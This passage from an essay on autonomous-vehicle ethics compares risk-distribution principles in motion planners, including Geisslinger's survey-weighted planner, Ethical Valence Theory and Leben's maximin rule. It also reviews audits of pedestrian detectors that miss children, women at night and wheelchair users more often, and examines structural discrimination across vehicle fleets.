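The 2022 paper gave the principles equal weights as an illustration and left the actual choice of weights to society. For the dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people compared two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second unhurt. Option B gave the first a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about equal risks (B) or avoiding the worst possible harm (A).

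After nine such questions, the software calculated the weights that best fitted each person's answers. For 80.6 per cent of the 247 people in the analysis, a single set of weights fitted all their answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. The average weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off person and 11.7 per cent for equality. Most participants were men and lived in or came from Germany, and the largest age group was 20 to 30, so these averages do not represent any country's population.

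The weights also mean something different in the planner. The survey scored the worst-off principle by the greatest harm, but the planner raises that harm to a power, γ, chosen to bring it into the same range as the other terms. A harm of 0.5 stays at 0.5 if γ is 1 but falls to about 0.001 if γ is 10. The choice of γ can therefore change the worst-off person's influence far more than the survey could.

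### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The comparison included a "selfish" planner that minimised only the AV's own risk and a baseline planner with no risk term. The table shows the total estimated harm from all collisions. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the AV minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

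| Planner | AV | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off person only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey's weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

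Including risk at all made the biggest difference. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56 per cent. People in other vehicles bore most of the extra harm. Harm to other vehicles rose by 1.07 and harm to the AV by only 0.51, although Geisslinger describes the change as shifting harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the AV.

The results give little support to combining the principles. The planner that minimised only total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the combined one. It caused only 0.08 more harm to pedestrians and cyclists, a difference that a single crash could reverse. The other terms therefore have to be justified by moral arguments. The simulation also could not test responsibility, because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the AV. Real drivers would prevent some of the crashes that this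 makes unavoidable.

The maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the selfish and combined planners. Without a limit, the combined planner caused a total harm of 15.21. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced this to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to slowing down or stopping, which can cause crashes when nobody else reacts.

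In another test, the AV came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming lorries. It overtook when there was no limit and stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million. The planner needed no rule about scooters or overtaking. It looked two seconds ahead, and further experiments showed that one second was too short to assess the risk of overtaking.

### Claims instead of sums

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different structure, called Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim on the car not to harm them, and the claim is stronger if the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a valence, a ranking based on their category that is meant to reflect what the public finds acceptable. A "moral profile" is the rule for settling conflicts between the claims.

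The theory separates two uses of a personal characteristic. An old person's fragility can strengthen their claim because they are likely to be hurt more badly, while any social preference for or against old people would enter through the valence. German law would forbid the second use in a dilemma. Evans and colleagues accept that rules of this kind may leave only broad categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". They also rule out adding claims together, so a group's claim is only as strong as the strongest claim within it. This prevents many weaker claims from outweighing one person's stronger claim, but a car might then hit five people to spare one who would be hurt slightly more.

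One profile, the "risk-averse altruist", protects the person with the highest valence unless the passenger's risk is severe. Another, the "threshold egoist", protects the passenger unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. The thresholds for a severe injury include an impact at 25 km/h for a pedestrian and a 28 km/h change in speed for a car's occupants in a frontal crash.

Suppose pedestrians have the highest valence and the car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall. If it would hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and the wall at 25 km/h, both profiles choose the wall. If it would hit either at 30 km/h, both injuries count as severe. Taken literally, the altruist's exception then protects the passenger and the egoist's exception protects the pedestrian, which is the opposite of what the names suggest. A regulator should therefore test what a profile does rather than approve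 it by its label.

This procedure takes over only when every available action would endanger a passenger or someone else, or break a traffic rule. A separate model handles ordinary driving. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, states that in normal conditions the car can satisfy everybody's claim to safety at once. That is true if people have a claim only not to be hit. If they also have a claim not to bear an unfair risk, the cyclist's and the occupant's claims conflict every time the car passes a cyclist, long before the procedure takes over. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) takes this second view and treats the distance a car keeps from others as a decision about fair risk.

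### Leben's algorithm and Keeling's criticism

Leben's Rawlsian algorithm maximises the lowest chance of survival. It is easy to code, and it doesn't require anyone to set weights for different principles or decide how much one person's survival is worth compared with another's.

Keeling rejects this answer in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, one of his three thought experiments shows that the maximin rule gives too much weight to the moral claims of the worst-off. In an invented case, one path gives one person a 1 per cent chance of dying and leaves everyone else safe. On the other path, twenty people are each certain to lose a leg and have a 0.9 per cent chance of dying. Leben's algorithm takes the second path because it considers only survival and ignores how many people are affected unless there is a tie.

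Geisslinger and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by including injuries in H, and the second by adding a term for total risk. But their worst-off term differs from Leben's rule because it ignores probability, whereas Leben's rule uses chances of survival, which already include the chance that a collision will happen. The high total harm of 27.91 for the "worst-off person only" planner therefore does not show how Leben's algorithm would perform.

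### What a reviewer should look for

Poszler's dissertation lists value-laden terms that need a technical definition before anyone can program them. For a risk-based planner, five assumptions deserve particular attention. Any of them can change the result of the cyclist example, in which the car takes position L if both people's risks count equally. The figures in the table are again invented.

| Assumption | Change to the example | Cost of L | Cost of R | Choice |
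|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | The AV is empty | 2 | 1 | R |
| Harm scale | Only deaths count; one in five seriously injured cyclists dies, and one in twenty occupants | 0.45 | 0.35 | R |
| Weights | The cyclist's risk counts 2.5 times | 6 | 5.5 | R |
| Time horizon | The planner looks too short a way ahead to see a later conflict with the lorry, so the occupant's risk in R appears to be 1 | 3 | 2 | R |
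| Cut-off for small risks | Any risk below 4 in a million counts as zero | 0 | 0 | Comfort and progress decide |

A motion planner may not count everyone it puts at risk. An AV usually cannot tell how many people are inside another vehicle, so a planner that assigns one risk to each road user may count a full bus as one person. A formula that covers only collisions with the AV will also leave out the injury if the AV frightens a cyclist into swerving into another vehicle.

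The power γ and the division by the number of road users act as weights without being labelled as weights, because both change how much a person's risk matters. The 2021 version of the planner also discounts risks further in the future, on the grounds that the car will have more time to avoid them. That is reasonable for a pedestrian five seconds ahead, but less so for an overtaking manoeuvre that the car cannot abandon halfway.

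A cut-off can set either a lower or an upper limit on risk. The one in the table discards small risks, so the planner can make the ride smoother by slightly endangering a cyclist, without counting the added risk. With an upper limit of 2.5 in a million for each person, R is forbidden because the occupant's risk is 3 in a million, and the car takes L however heavily the designer weights the cyclist. A reviewer therefore has to examine the cut-offs and weights together, and also check the risk estimates they are applied to, because a bad forecast can lead to a bad decision even when the weights are well chosen.

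### Planners without written weights

A planner trained end to end, from sensor data to a path, may have no w that a reviewer can read, but it still chooses between L and R whenever it passes a cyclist. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet people can rightly call the result discriminatory. The same applies to a network that always drives close to cyclists, even if nobody programmed it to.

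A network that learns by imitating human drivers will tend to learn how much room they leave for cyclists, including any preference for the drivers' own safety that this distance reflects. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the objection that watching people teaches an AV what is common, not what is ethical. If the network learns from rewards instead, the weights written into the reward for training can be absent from the finished planner.

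Experiments published in 2026 show that reading the training rewards is not enough to predict how a system will behave. Nobody could have predicted from the reward weights chosen by Mbrice and colleagues that their trained module would swerve only to the right. Nobody instructed Qwen-2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, to yield more often to people with lighter skin, but it did. Researchers found both patterns by testing behaviour.

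A reviewer can estimate a hidden weight in the same way. In the cyclist example, suppose the reviewer keeps every risk fixed except the occupant's risk in position R, x. The two positions have the same total weighted risk when 2w + 1 = w + x, so w = x − 1. If the planner takes R whenever x is below 2.5 and L whenever it is above, it behaves as if the cyclist had a weight of 1.5. This assumes that the reviewer has good independent estimates of the risks and that the planner is trading them off rather than, for example, following the lane markings.

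The tester also has to vary other features of the scene. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) provide a useful starting point in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, for which they asked 18 specialists about an AV stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty for now, but the car cannot detect a safe place to pass, and its passenger is on the way to an important meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the traffic rule and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other.

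Suryana and colleagues conclude that an AV's behaviour should respond to the reasons people would give for a manoeuvre. A tester can check this in a learned planner by changing one reason at a time in simulation. Repainting the line should affect the manoeuvre less than putting an oncoming car in the other lane. If the planner passes closer to a cyclist when only the colour of the cyclist's jacket changes, it is responding to something nobody would defend as a reason.

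Such tests cover only the situations their designers included. A network that behaves as if w were 1.5 by day might behave as if it were 0.8 at night, whereas a written weight stays the same unless the code changes it. Developers can recover some control by having the network generate several paths and using a written cost function to choose among them. They can then inspect the weights, but the cost function cannot select position R if the network never generates it. Retraining can also change the implied weight without anyone editing a number, so developers have to repeat the tests for every new version of the software.

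## Testing the estimates that the planner relies on

A planner that gives everyone the same weight can still treat people unequally if the software detects some of them less reliably than others. In the case of the three manoeuvres, a planner that minimises expected deaths mounts the pavement to avoid four pedestrians, but the software might detect only one of them. According to *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem* (Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2018), this could happen if sensors measure the space a group fills instead of the number of people in it.

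| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths as the planner calculates them | True expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The planner now brakes, which raises true expected deaths from 0.5 to 1.0. It followed its rule correctly, but its estimate left out the three pedestrians it failed to detect.

Other rules are vulnerable to other errors. The maximin rule brakes whether the software detects one pedestrian or four, because each faces the same 25 per cent risk. But if the software misses the person on the pavement, the route onto the pavement appears to endanger nobody. The maximin planner then takes that route and exposes that person to a 50 per cent risk, as does the planner designed to spare uninvolved people.

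### Who the detectors miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Researchers compare these boxes with hand-drawn ones. They usually count a person as found if the two boxes' overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the proportion of people with no matching box. A detection disparity is a difference in how reliably a perception system detects members of different groups.

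Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of two detectors on American street images labelled by skin tone. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes in the wrong place. When a box had to overlap the labelled one by 75 per cent to count as correct, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for darker-skinned ones. At 50 per cent the gap almost disappeared (92.0 against 91.4). The detectors found both groups about equally well but placed boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. Exact placement matters more when a car is steering past someone than when it is only braking.

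The test set contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians.

A larger audit has changed its conclusion about skin tone. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets and at first reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.52 percentage points. The latest version has a new title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and finds almost no average difference. It uses the 50 per cent overlap, at which Wilson and colleagues had also found very little. These are its average miss rates, in per cent:

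| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Male | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Female | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter skin | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker skin | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The gap for children is by far the largest and was statistically significant for all eight detectors. The sex gap appears mainly at night, when six of the eight missed significantly more women than men. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they take up fewer pixels.

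Choosing a more accurate detector would not solve this. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best in the test, missed 5.1 per cent of adults and 26.6 per cent of children, a rate about five times as high. PRNet, the worst overall, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children.

The average rates show how an impartial rule could fail children in the three-manoeuvre case. If the software missed each pedestrian independently, it would detect at most one of the four about 4 per cent of the time for adults and 23 per cent for children. The rule does not use age, but it would lack the information it needs about five times as often when the pedestrians were children.

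A pedestrian's posture also affects how often detectors miss them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, counting a detection only if its confidence score was at least 0.25. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together, who are often standing still, than for people in a walking stance. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind. When a lower-body joint was hidden, as it might be by a parked car, the miss rate was about 21 points higher.

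Training that narrows one gap in a detector's performance can widen another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave a general-purpose detector extra training on pedestrians, the effect of a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, but the gap between side and rear views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

In ordinary photographs, it is hard to separate a person's characteristics from the lighting, the distance and the background. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, therefore added a driving simulator that let them control the weather and the pedestrians. They found that skin tone and body size affected detection, but that the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene. An audit should therefore still cover skin tone, even though the average gap in Li and colleagues' latest results is tiny.

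### Research detectors and real cars

These audits tested cameras on single images, but many AVs also have lidar and radar, and they follow a person over many frames. If misses were independent, software that missed a child in 44 per cent of frames would miss the same child in ten consecutive frames only about once in 3,800 attempts. But real misses tend to persist, because a van that hides a child in one frame usually still hides the child in the next. Even a short delay is dangerous. In the earlier braking example, a half-second delay doubled the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian.

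Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than a camera, but it does not always provide a backup. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses the public driving dataset nuScenes and reports that 13.7 per cent of pedestrians were detected only by the camera, compared with 5.3 per cent of cars. Across all types of object, such cases were most common between 10 and 30 m away, a range in which a car at 50 km/h may have to begin an emergency stop. If the camera is also less reliable for children, lidar will not correct the error in those cases.

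*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than camera-based ones, but their results depended more on whether a person was moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) finds that combining the two sensors only marginally improves pedestrian detection on another standard dataset.

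Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries would be hard to explain if its cars overlooked a quarter of adults, so the absolute miss rates in these audits probably do not apply to its fleet. But an average across all pedestrians cannot show whether children or wheelchair users benefit as much as everyone else. Cheaper systems may also be more like the research detectors. The journalist Kea Wilson (2025) reported continuing problems with emergency braking, a driver-assistance feature in ordinary cars, in *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night*. The audits are most useful to an assessor as a list of gaps to look for in the actual vehicle.

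### What a typical road user looks like and does

A detector learns what a person looks like from its training images. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic ask whether a detector trained on photographs from a single region would be worse at recognising people elsewhere whose dress or posture is different. The labels add another assumption, because developers can measure only the differences between people that the labels record.

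Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that the main driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. Without that label, nobody can calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. Li and colleagues left disability out of their audit because they could not identify it consistently in images from vehicle cameras.

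Researchers have begun to fill this gap. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. Liu and colleagues filmed outdoors and labelled more than 28,000 images, with separate categories for people who propel their own wheelchairs and people pushed by someone else. But their camera stood on a 4 m pole in a car park, and the people in the wheelchairs were graduate students playing a role, who may sit and move quite differently from people who use a wheelchair every day.

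Even the label "wheelchair" covers many shapes. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether software can tell manual from powered chairs. The models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. These results help designers make AVs accessible to passengers, but they do not measure how often a moving car overlooks a wheelchair user in the road.

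The label can also determine how the car expects someone to move. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Pathiraja and colleagues quote the finding that the software classified her "as an unknown object, as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle", with different expectations about her path. American accident investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors had detected something in the road, but the software's assumptions about where people walk made the detection less useful.

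Moura (2022), in a brief for the American Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, describes a test with images of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. According to the passage that Nonprofit Quarterly quotes, the system did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on, in which case it would have hit her. Moura calls the evidence for such failures anecdotal, and one test cannot show how common they are, but it is a reason why assessors should include people who move in unusual ways in their tests.

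Prediction can fail even when the label is right. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023) notes that many models apply one average pattern of behaviour to everyone. Suppose a model uses a walking speed of 1.4 m/s for all pedestrians, but a man with a walking frame moves at 0.8 m/s. The model predicts that he will cross a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds, but he needs 4.4. A car at 50 km/h travels about 26 m in those extra 1.9 seconds. A good system will correct its forecast as it tracks him, but it has little time to do so if he appears from behind a parked van.

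### Whose injuries the model predicts

Injury models can be wrong about people whom the car has detected perfectly. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula, for example, does not include age. In a collision with a 1,500 kg car, an 80 kg adult undergoes about 95 per cent of the change in velocity and a 20 kg child about 99 per cent. The formula therefore predicts almost the same injury for both, even though the front of the car may strike the child's head or chest and the adult's legs.

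The choice of crash-test dummies matters too. The Hybrid III dummy, which US rules have allowed in frontal tests since 1986, represents a man about 1.75 m tall who weighs about 78 kg. The usual female dummy is largely a scaled-down version, 1.5 m tall. Carmakers design seat belts and airbags to do well in these tests, so people whose bodies differ from the dummies may get less protection. If a developer also uses dummy measurements to predict injuries, the software's predictions may not reflect that difference.

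Records of real crashes include women, but a single curve fitted to everyone predicts an average risk. In 2011 Dipan Bose and colleagues found that American women wearing seat belts had 47 per cent higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes. Later federal research found a much smaller gap between women and men in the risk of death in newer cars.

An error of this size could change the manoeuvre. Suppose the injury model puts the passenger's risk of death at the barrier at 45 per cent. A planner that minimises expected deaths will hit the barrier, because the pavement carries 0.5 expected deaths. If the passenger is a woman whose odds of dying are 47 per cent higher than the model assumes, her true risk is about 55 per cent, and the pavement would have been the choice under the planner's own rule. (The example borrows the injury figure for illustration; it is not an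 estimate of women's risk of death.)

Developers could use the injury curve of a more fragile person for everyone, so the car would not need to identify anyone's sex or age. But if they did this only for people inside the car, the planner would protect its passengers more and shift risk onto people outside. Better data would avoid that trade-off. In November 2025, the US Department of Transportation presented the design of a new crash-test dummy modelled on a woman's body.

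### Whether estimates should decide who dies

Some critics would not let a car make these choices even with better data. According to *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (JafariNaimi, 2018), supporters of AVs accept that algorithms will decide who dies in some crashes and present this as necessary for having fewer crashes. JafariNaimi thinks that enthusiasm for the technology has made this trade-off look inevitable, and argues that nobody should program cars to kill. Her project page at the University of Washington, *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*, calls instead for rethinking mobility and the design of cities, with attention to the "systemic biases and power structures that make certain groups more vulnerable".

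The audits strengthen this argument. To choose between people, a planner has to classify them and predict what will happen to them, and both steps can produce more errors for some groups than for others. Those groups may already be at greater risk on the road. If a planner gives a precise number to a risk that nobody has measured for wheelchair users, the number may make the choice look better founded than it is.

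Defenders of estimates can reply that measurement has already exposed some of these errors and helped to reduce them. Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned pedestrians three times as much weight in training, and the detector's score for them at 75 per cent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3. The score for lighter-skinned pedestrians also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only slightly. Even a car that always brakes instead of choosing between victims needs estimates, because it has to recognise that there is a person to brake for.

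This reply shows that a car cannot entirely avoid relying on biased estimates, but JafariNaimi's objection still counts against rules that need more detail than the sensors can reliably provide. Braking for any large object in the lane requires much less information than comparing four pedestrians' chances of death with a passenger's. A designer who wants the car to make that comparison should have to show that the estimates are accurate enough for every group affected. Where no such evidence exists, as with wheelchair users in the main driving datasets, a simpler rule is easier to justify.

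### Checks an assessor can run

Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic recommend testing for unfairness in each component, in the whole car, and in the wider network of vehicles and services. For the whole car, an assessor can use drives recorded with every sensor switched on and measure the distance at which the software first detected each person and kept tracking them. At 50 km/h, a car with a half-second delay needs about 19 m to stop on a dry road. The assessor should compare how often the car detects adults, children and wheelchair users while they are still at least that far away, by day, at night and in rain.

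Tests of a detector must use the same confidence threshold as the car. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, one detector missed 6 per cent of pedestrians when it accepted every detection and 62 per cent when it accepted only those scoring at least 0.75. A high threshold prevents needless braking, but the developer should show which groups of pedestrians it causes the car to miss.

Each group also needs a large enough sample. Li and colleagues had 591 labelled children. Even if a car detected all 591, that would rule out only miss rates above about one in 200, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out miss rates above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 children with none missed. Several frames of the same child should not count as separate children.

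A simulator can repeat one scene while changing only the pedestrian's height, skin tone, clothing or mobility aid. If the car brakes later for one version, chance variations in traffic cannot explain the difference. Assessors need to repeat some of these tests on a track with realistic dummies, because a simulated wheelchair may not reflect laser pulses as a real one does.

When testing predictions of movement, the assessor should count large errors as well as calculate the average error. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026), a change in training cut the average error by about 10 per cent, from 0.210 to 0.190 m, but cut the number of predictions with an average error above 1 m by 35 per cent, from 247 to 161. The test set should include recorded movements of people who walk slowly, stop halfway,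 or travel backwards in a wheelchair, and disabled people should help to choose these recordings.

Injury estimates also need to be checked group by group. Where the model predicts a 30 per cent chance of serious injury, about 30 per cent of the women and about 30 per cent of the men should have been seriously injured. The assessor can repeat this comparison for children and older people, and mark the estimate as unsupported for any group with too few records.

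Finally, the assessor can feed the errors found in these tests into the planner. In a simulated dilemma, the assessor deletes one person, lowers another's predicted walking speed or raises a passenger's estimated injury risk, then checks whether the manoeuvre changes and how much the change adds to the true expected harm. If deleting one of four pedestrians from the input makes the car steer towards the other three, the developer needs either better detection or a rule that depends less on the number of people.

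## Checking who bears the risk across a fleet

Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same cost function, so one that seems fair in a single crash can still put the same people at risk repeatedly. An assessor who has checked the weights and estimates therefore still has to add up who gets hurt across the fleet.

### One rule in thousands of vehicles

Suppose that in 1,000 dilemma cases a vehicle must hit either a cyclist or a motorcyclist. If 52 per cent of human drivers steer away from the motorcyclist, they hit 520 cyclists and 480 motorcyclists. A motion planner, however, takes the path with the lowest score, no matter how small the difference. If hitting the cyclist scores 0.50 and hitting the motorcyclist scores 0.51 in every case, a fleet that shares the formula hits 1,000 cyclists and no motorcyclists. Real crashes differ in speed and angle, so the result would be less extreme, but the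 small difference in score would always favour the motorcyclist.

The legal scholar Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that such patterns can become structural discrimination, a lasting disadvantage to a group that arises from how a system works, whether or not anyone intends it. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes a hair salon that requires its staff to show their hair. The owner may only want to impress customers, but the rule shuts out some Muslim applicants. If most salons had the same rule, these applicants would struggle to find work in the trade.

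A fleet-wide pattern can appear even if companies don't share code. Liu expects learning systems with similar goals and constraints to converge on similar behaviour. The law may not help the people harmed by such a pattern, because American courts have demanded proof of discriminatory intent in comparable disputes over urban planning, and a formula that minimises total harm gives a claimant little evidence of intent.

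Besides repetition across a fleet, Liu discusses two other sources of structural discrimination: vehicles that favour their occupants, and cities that rebuild their streets around AVs.

### Favouring the people inside

In the trolley problem, the bystander gains nothing from either choice, but a carmaker has a stake because the people inside the car are its customers. Liu argues that the designer's question may therefore shift from which collision does the least harm to which is safest for the passenger. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that a car designed purely to protect its occupants should hit the lightest object available. Such a car would hit a child rather than an adult without using age as a factor.

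In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, appeared to endorse putting a car's occupants first in an interview with the magazine *Car and Driver*. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, quotes him as saying "Save the one in the car." He reasoned that because crashes are chaotic, nobody could know what would happen next to people outside if the car were sacrificed for them. The car should therefore protect the people who are sure to be saved.

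A car's better odds of saving its occupants are a reason to take uncertainty into account, but not to give occupants extra weight. Suppose a car can choose between a 90 per cent chance of saving its passenger and a 60 per cent chance of saving two pedestrians together. The expected number of lives saved is 0.9 for the passenger and 1.2 for the pedestrians. These figures already include the pedestrians' worse odds, so giving the passenger extra weight for that reason would count the uncertainty twice.

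Daimler, the parent company, soon said that the quotation was wrong. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Daimler added that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and that its engineers were trying to avoid such dilemmas. Jalopnik thought the company could not win, because a luxury brand that protects its customers at pedestrians' expense sounds monstrous, while few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them.

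The statement corrects the company's official position, but it does not show how the cars would behave. A car's position in the lane can shift risk from its occupants to other road users even if nobody decided that it should. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, warned that a manufacturer could hide self-protection in a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. Such trends emerge slowly, because even an assessor who knew exactly how many pedestrian injuries to expect could not distinguish a 10 per cent excess from chance until the expected number reached about 400. Goodall therefore wanted developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on open standards beforehand.

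But commercial pressure does not always favour occupants. Cruise lost its permits after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, and any robotaxi company depends on the goodwill of cities full of pedestrians. Liu's account of the incentives fits privately owned cars better than robotaxis.

### Devices that buy protection

Liu also imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes AVs steer away from whoever carries it and towards someone else. Society might first give it to a few people it considers especially valuable, such as leading scientists. Insurers and customer loyalty schemes might then sell it, or a government might award it for good behaviour. Because the device would be useless if everyone had one, Liu expects a ranking to develop in which AVs spare people of higher status at the expense of people of lower status.

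Such a device shifts risk onto people who don't carry one, as a simple model shows. In the model, cars face 1,000 dilemmas, and in each they must hit one of two people picked at random from a population in which half carry a device. If the cars ignore the devices, they hit about 500 people with a device and 500 without. If the cars obey them, they hit about 250 with a device and 750 without. The total stays at 1,000. If everyone then buys a device, it no longer protects anyone, but everyone has paid for it. The IEET essay contrasts this with health insurance, where one person's extra cover need not come at a poorer person's expense.

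Part of the technology already exists in a German project, Schutzranzen ("protective backpack"), which Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic describe. Transponders in schoolbags warn nearby drivers through an app. A warning that makes a driver slow down protects the child without putting anyone else at greater risk. But Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic ask what would happen if AVs used signals from everyone's phones in their decisions, since some phones report positions more accurately than others and some people have a flat battery or no phone. A designer could let the car use these signals to brake earlier but not to compare possible victims. The assessor would still need to test the car with people who carry no device.

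### Streets without pedestrians

Liu's concern about streets rests on history. As the American car industry grew in the 1920s, new laws against jaywalking pushed pedestrians off the road. Copenhagen's driverless metro works well partly because people cannot walk on its tracks, and a city could use the same argument to keep them off roads used by AVs. People would lose a place to walk and protest, and concrete barriers are harder to undo than a law. These precedents don't show that AVs are having this effect, and robotaxis have so far shared ordinary streets.

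Excluding pedestrians from streets can reduce deaths without making walking safer. If pedestrian deaths fall by 20 per cent because people walk 20 per cent less, each kilometre on foot is as dangerous as before. An assessor should therefore record how far people walk as well as how many die.

### The rider with the helmet

Goodall gives an example in which an AV must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A planner that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Given a choice between two cars, it would also hit the one with the better safety rating. Goodall thinks many people would find this unfair because it targets those who paid for safety. Goodall's book chapter from the same year, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), adds that the rule could consistently benefit riders without helmets at the expense of those who wear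 them.

Targeting riders who wear helmets would be unfair even if none of them stopped wearing one, because the planner would treat a precaution that reduces the harm they might suffer as a reason to hit them. Lin fears that some riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets, but that seems unlikely, for the same reason that the maximin rule would hardly discourage better airbags.

The Open Roboethics initiative's *Results* reports a reader poll on this case. Only 2 per cent wanted the car to hit the rider with the helmet, and 10 per cent chose the rider without one. Another 45 per cent wanted the car only to brake and leave the rest to chance, 3 per cent preferred a random number, and 30 per cent thought the car should not be able to detect helmets. Yet when asked for a general rule, 52 per cent favoured minimising overall harm. The initiative gives no sample size, and the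 readers chose to take part, so these figures do not represent the public, but they suggest that people may support a general rule and still reject its result in a particular case.

### What a count of lives leaves out

Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic think the trolley problem is intrinsically unfair because it assumes that different people's lives have different values. They want engineers to work on how to avoid killing anyone instead of on whom to kill. Their objection applies to the Moral Machine, which asked people to choose between executives and homeless people, but not to Foot's tram, where every life counts the same and only the numbers differ. Still, they are right to worry about how this framing affects design, because designers who see a crash as a choice between victims will look for features that distinguish one victim from another.

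Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, finds injustice even in a rule that counts every life equally. He considers a state-imposed rule that saves the larger group, whether it is inside the vehicle or outside. Aristotle held that justice treats equals equally and unequals unequally, and Bracanović argues that passengers and pedestrians are unequal in three respects:

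- **Benefit:** passengers gain more from AVs, since they travel faster and can work or sleep on the way.
- **Exposure:** pedestrians have no metal shell around them, and they account for 98 per cent of deaths in crashes that involve pedestrians.
- **Responsibility:** pedestrians still answer for how they behave in traffic, while passengers leave that to the manufacturer or the state.

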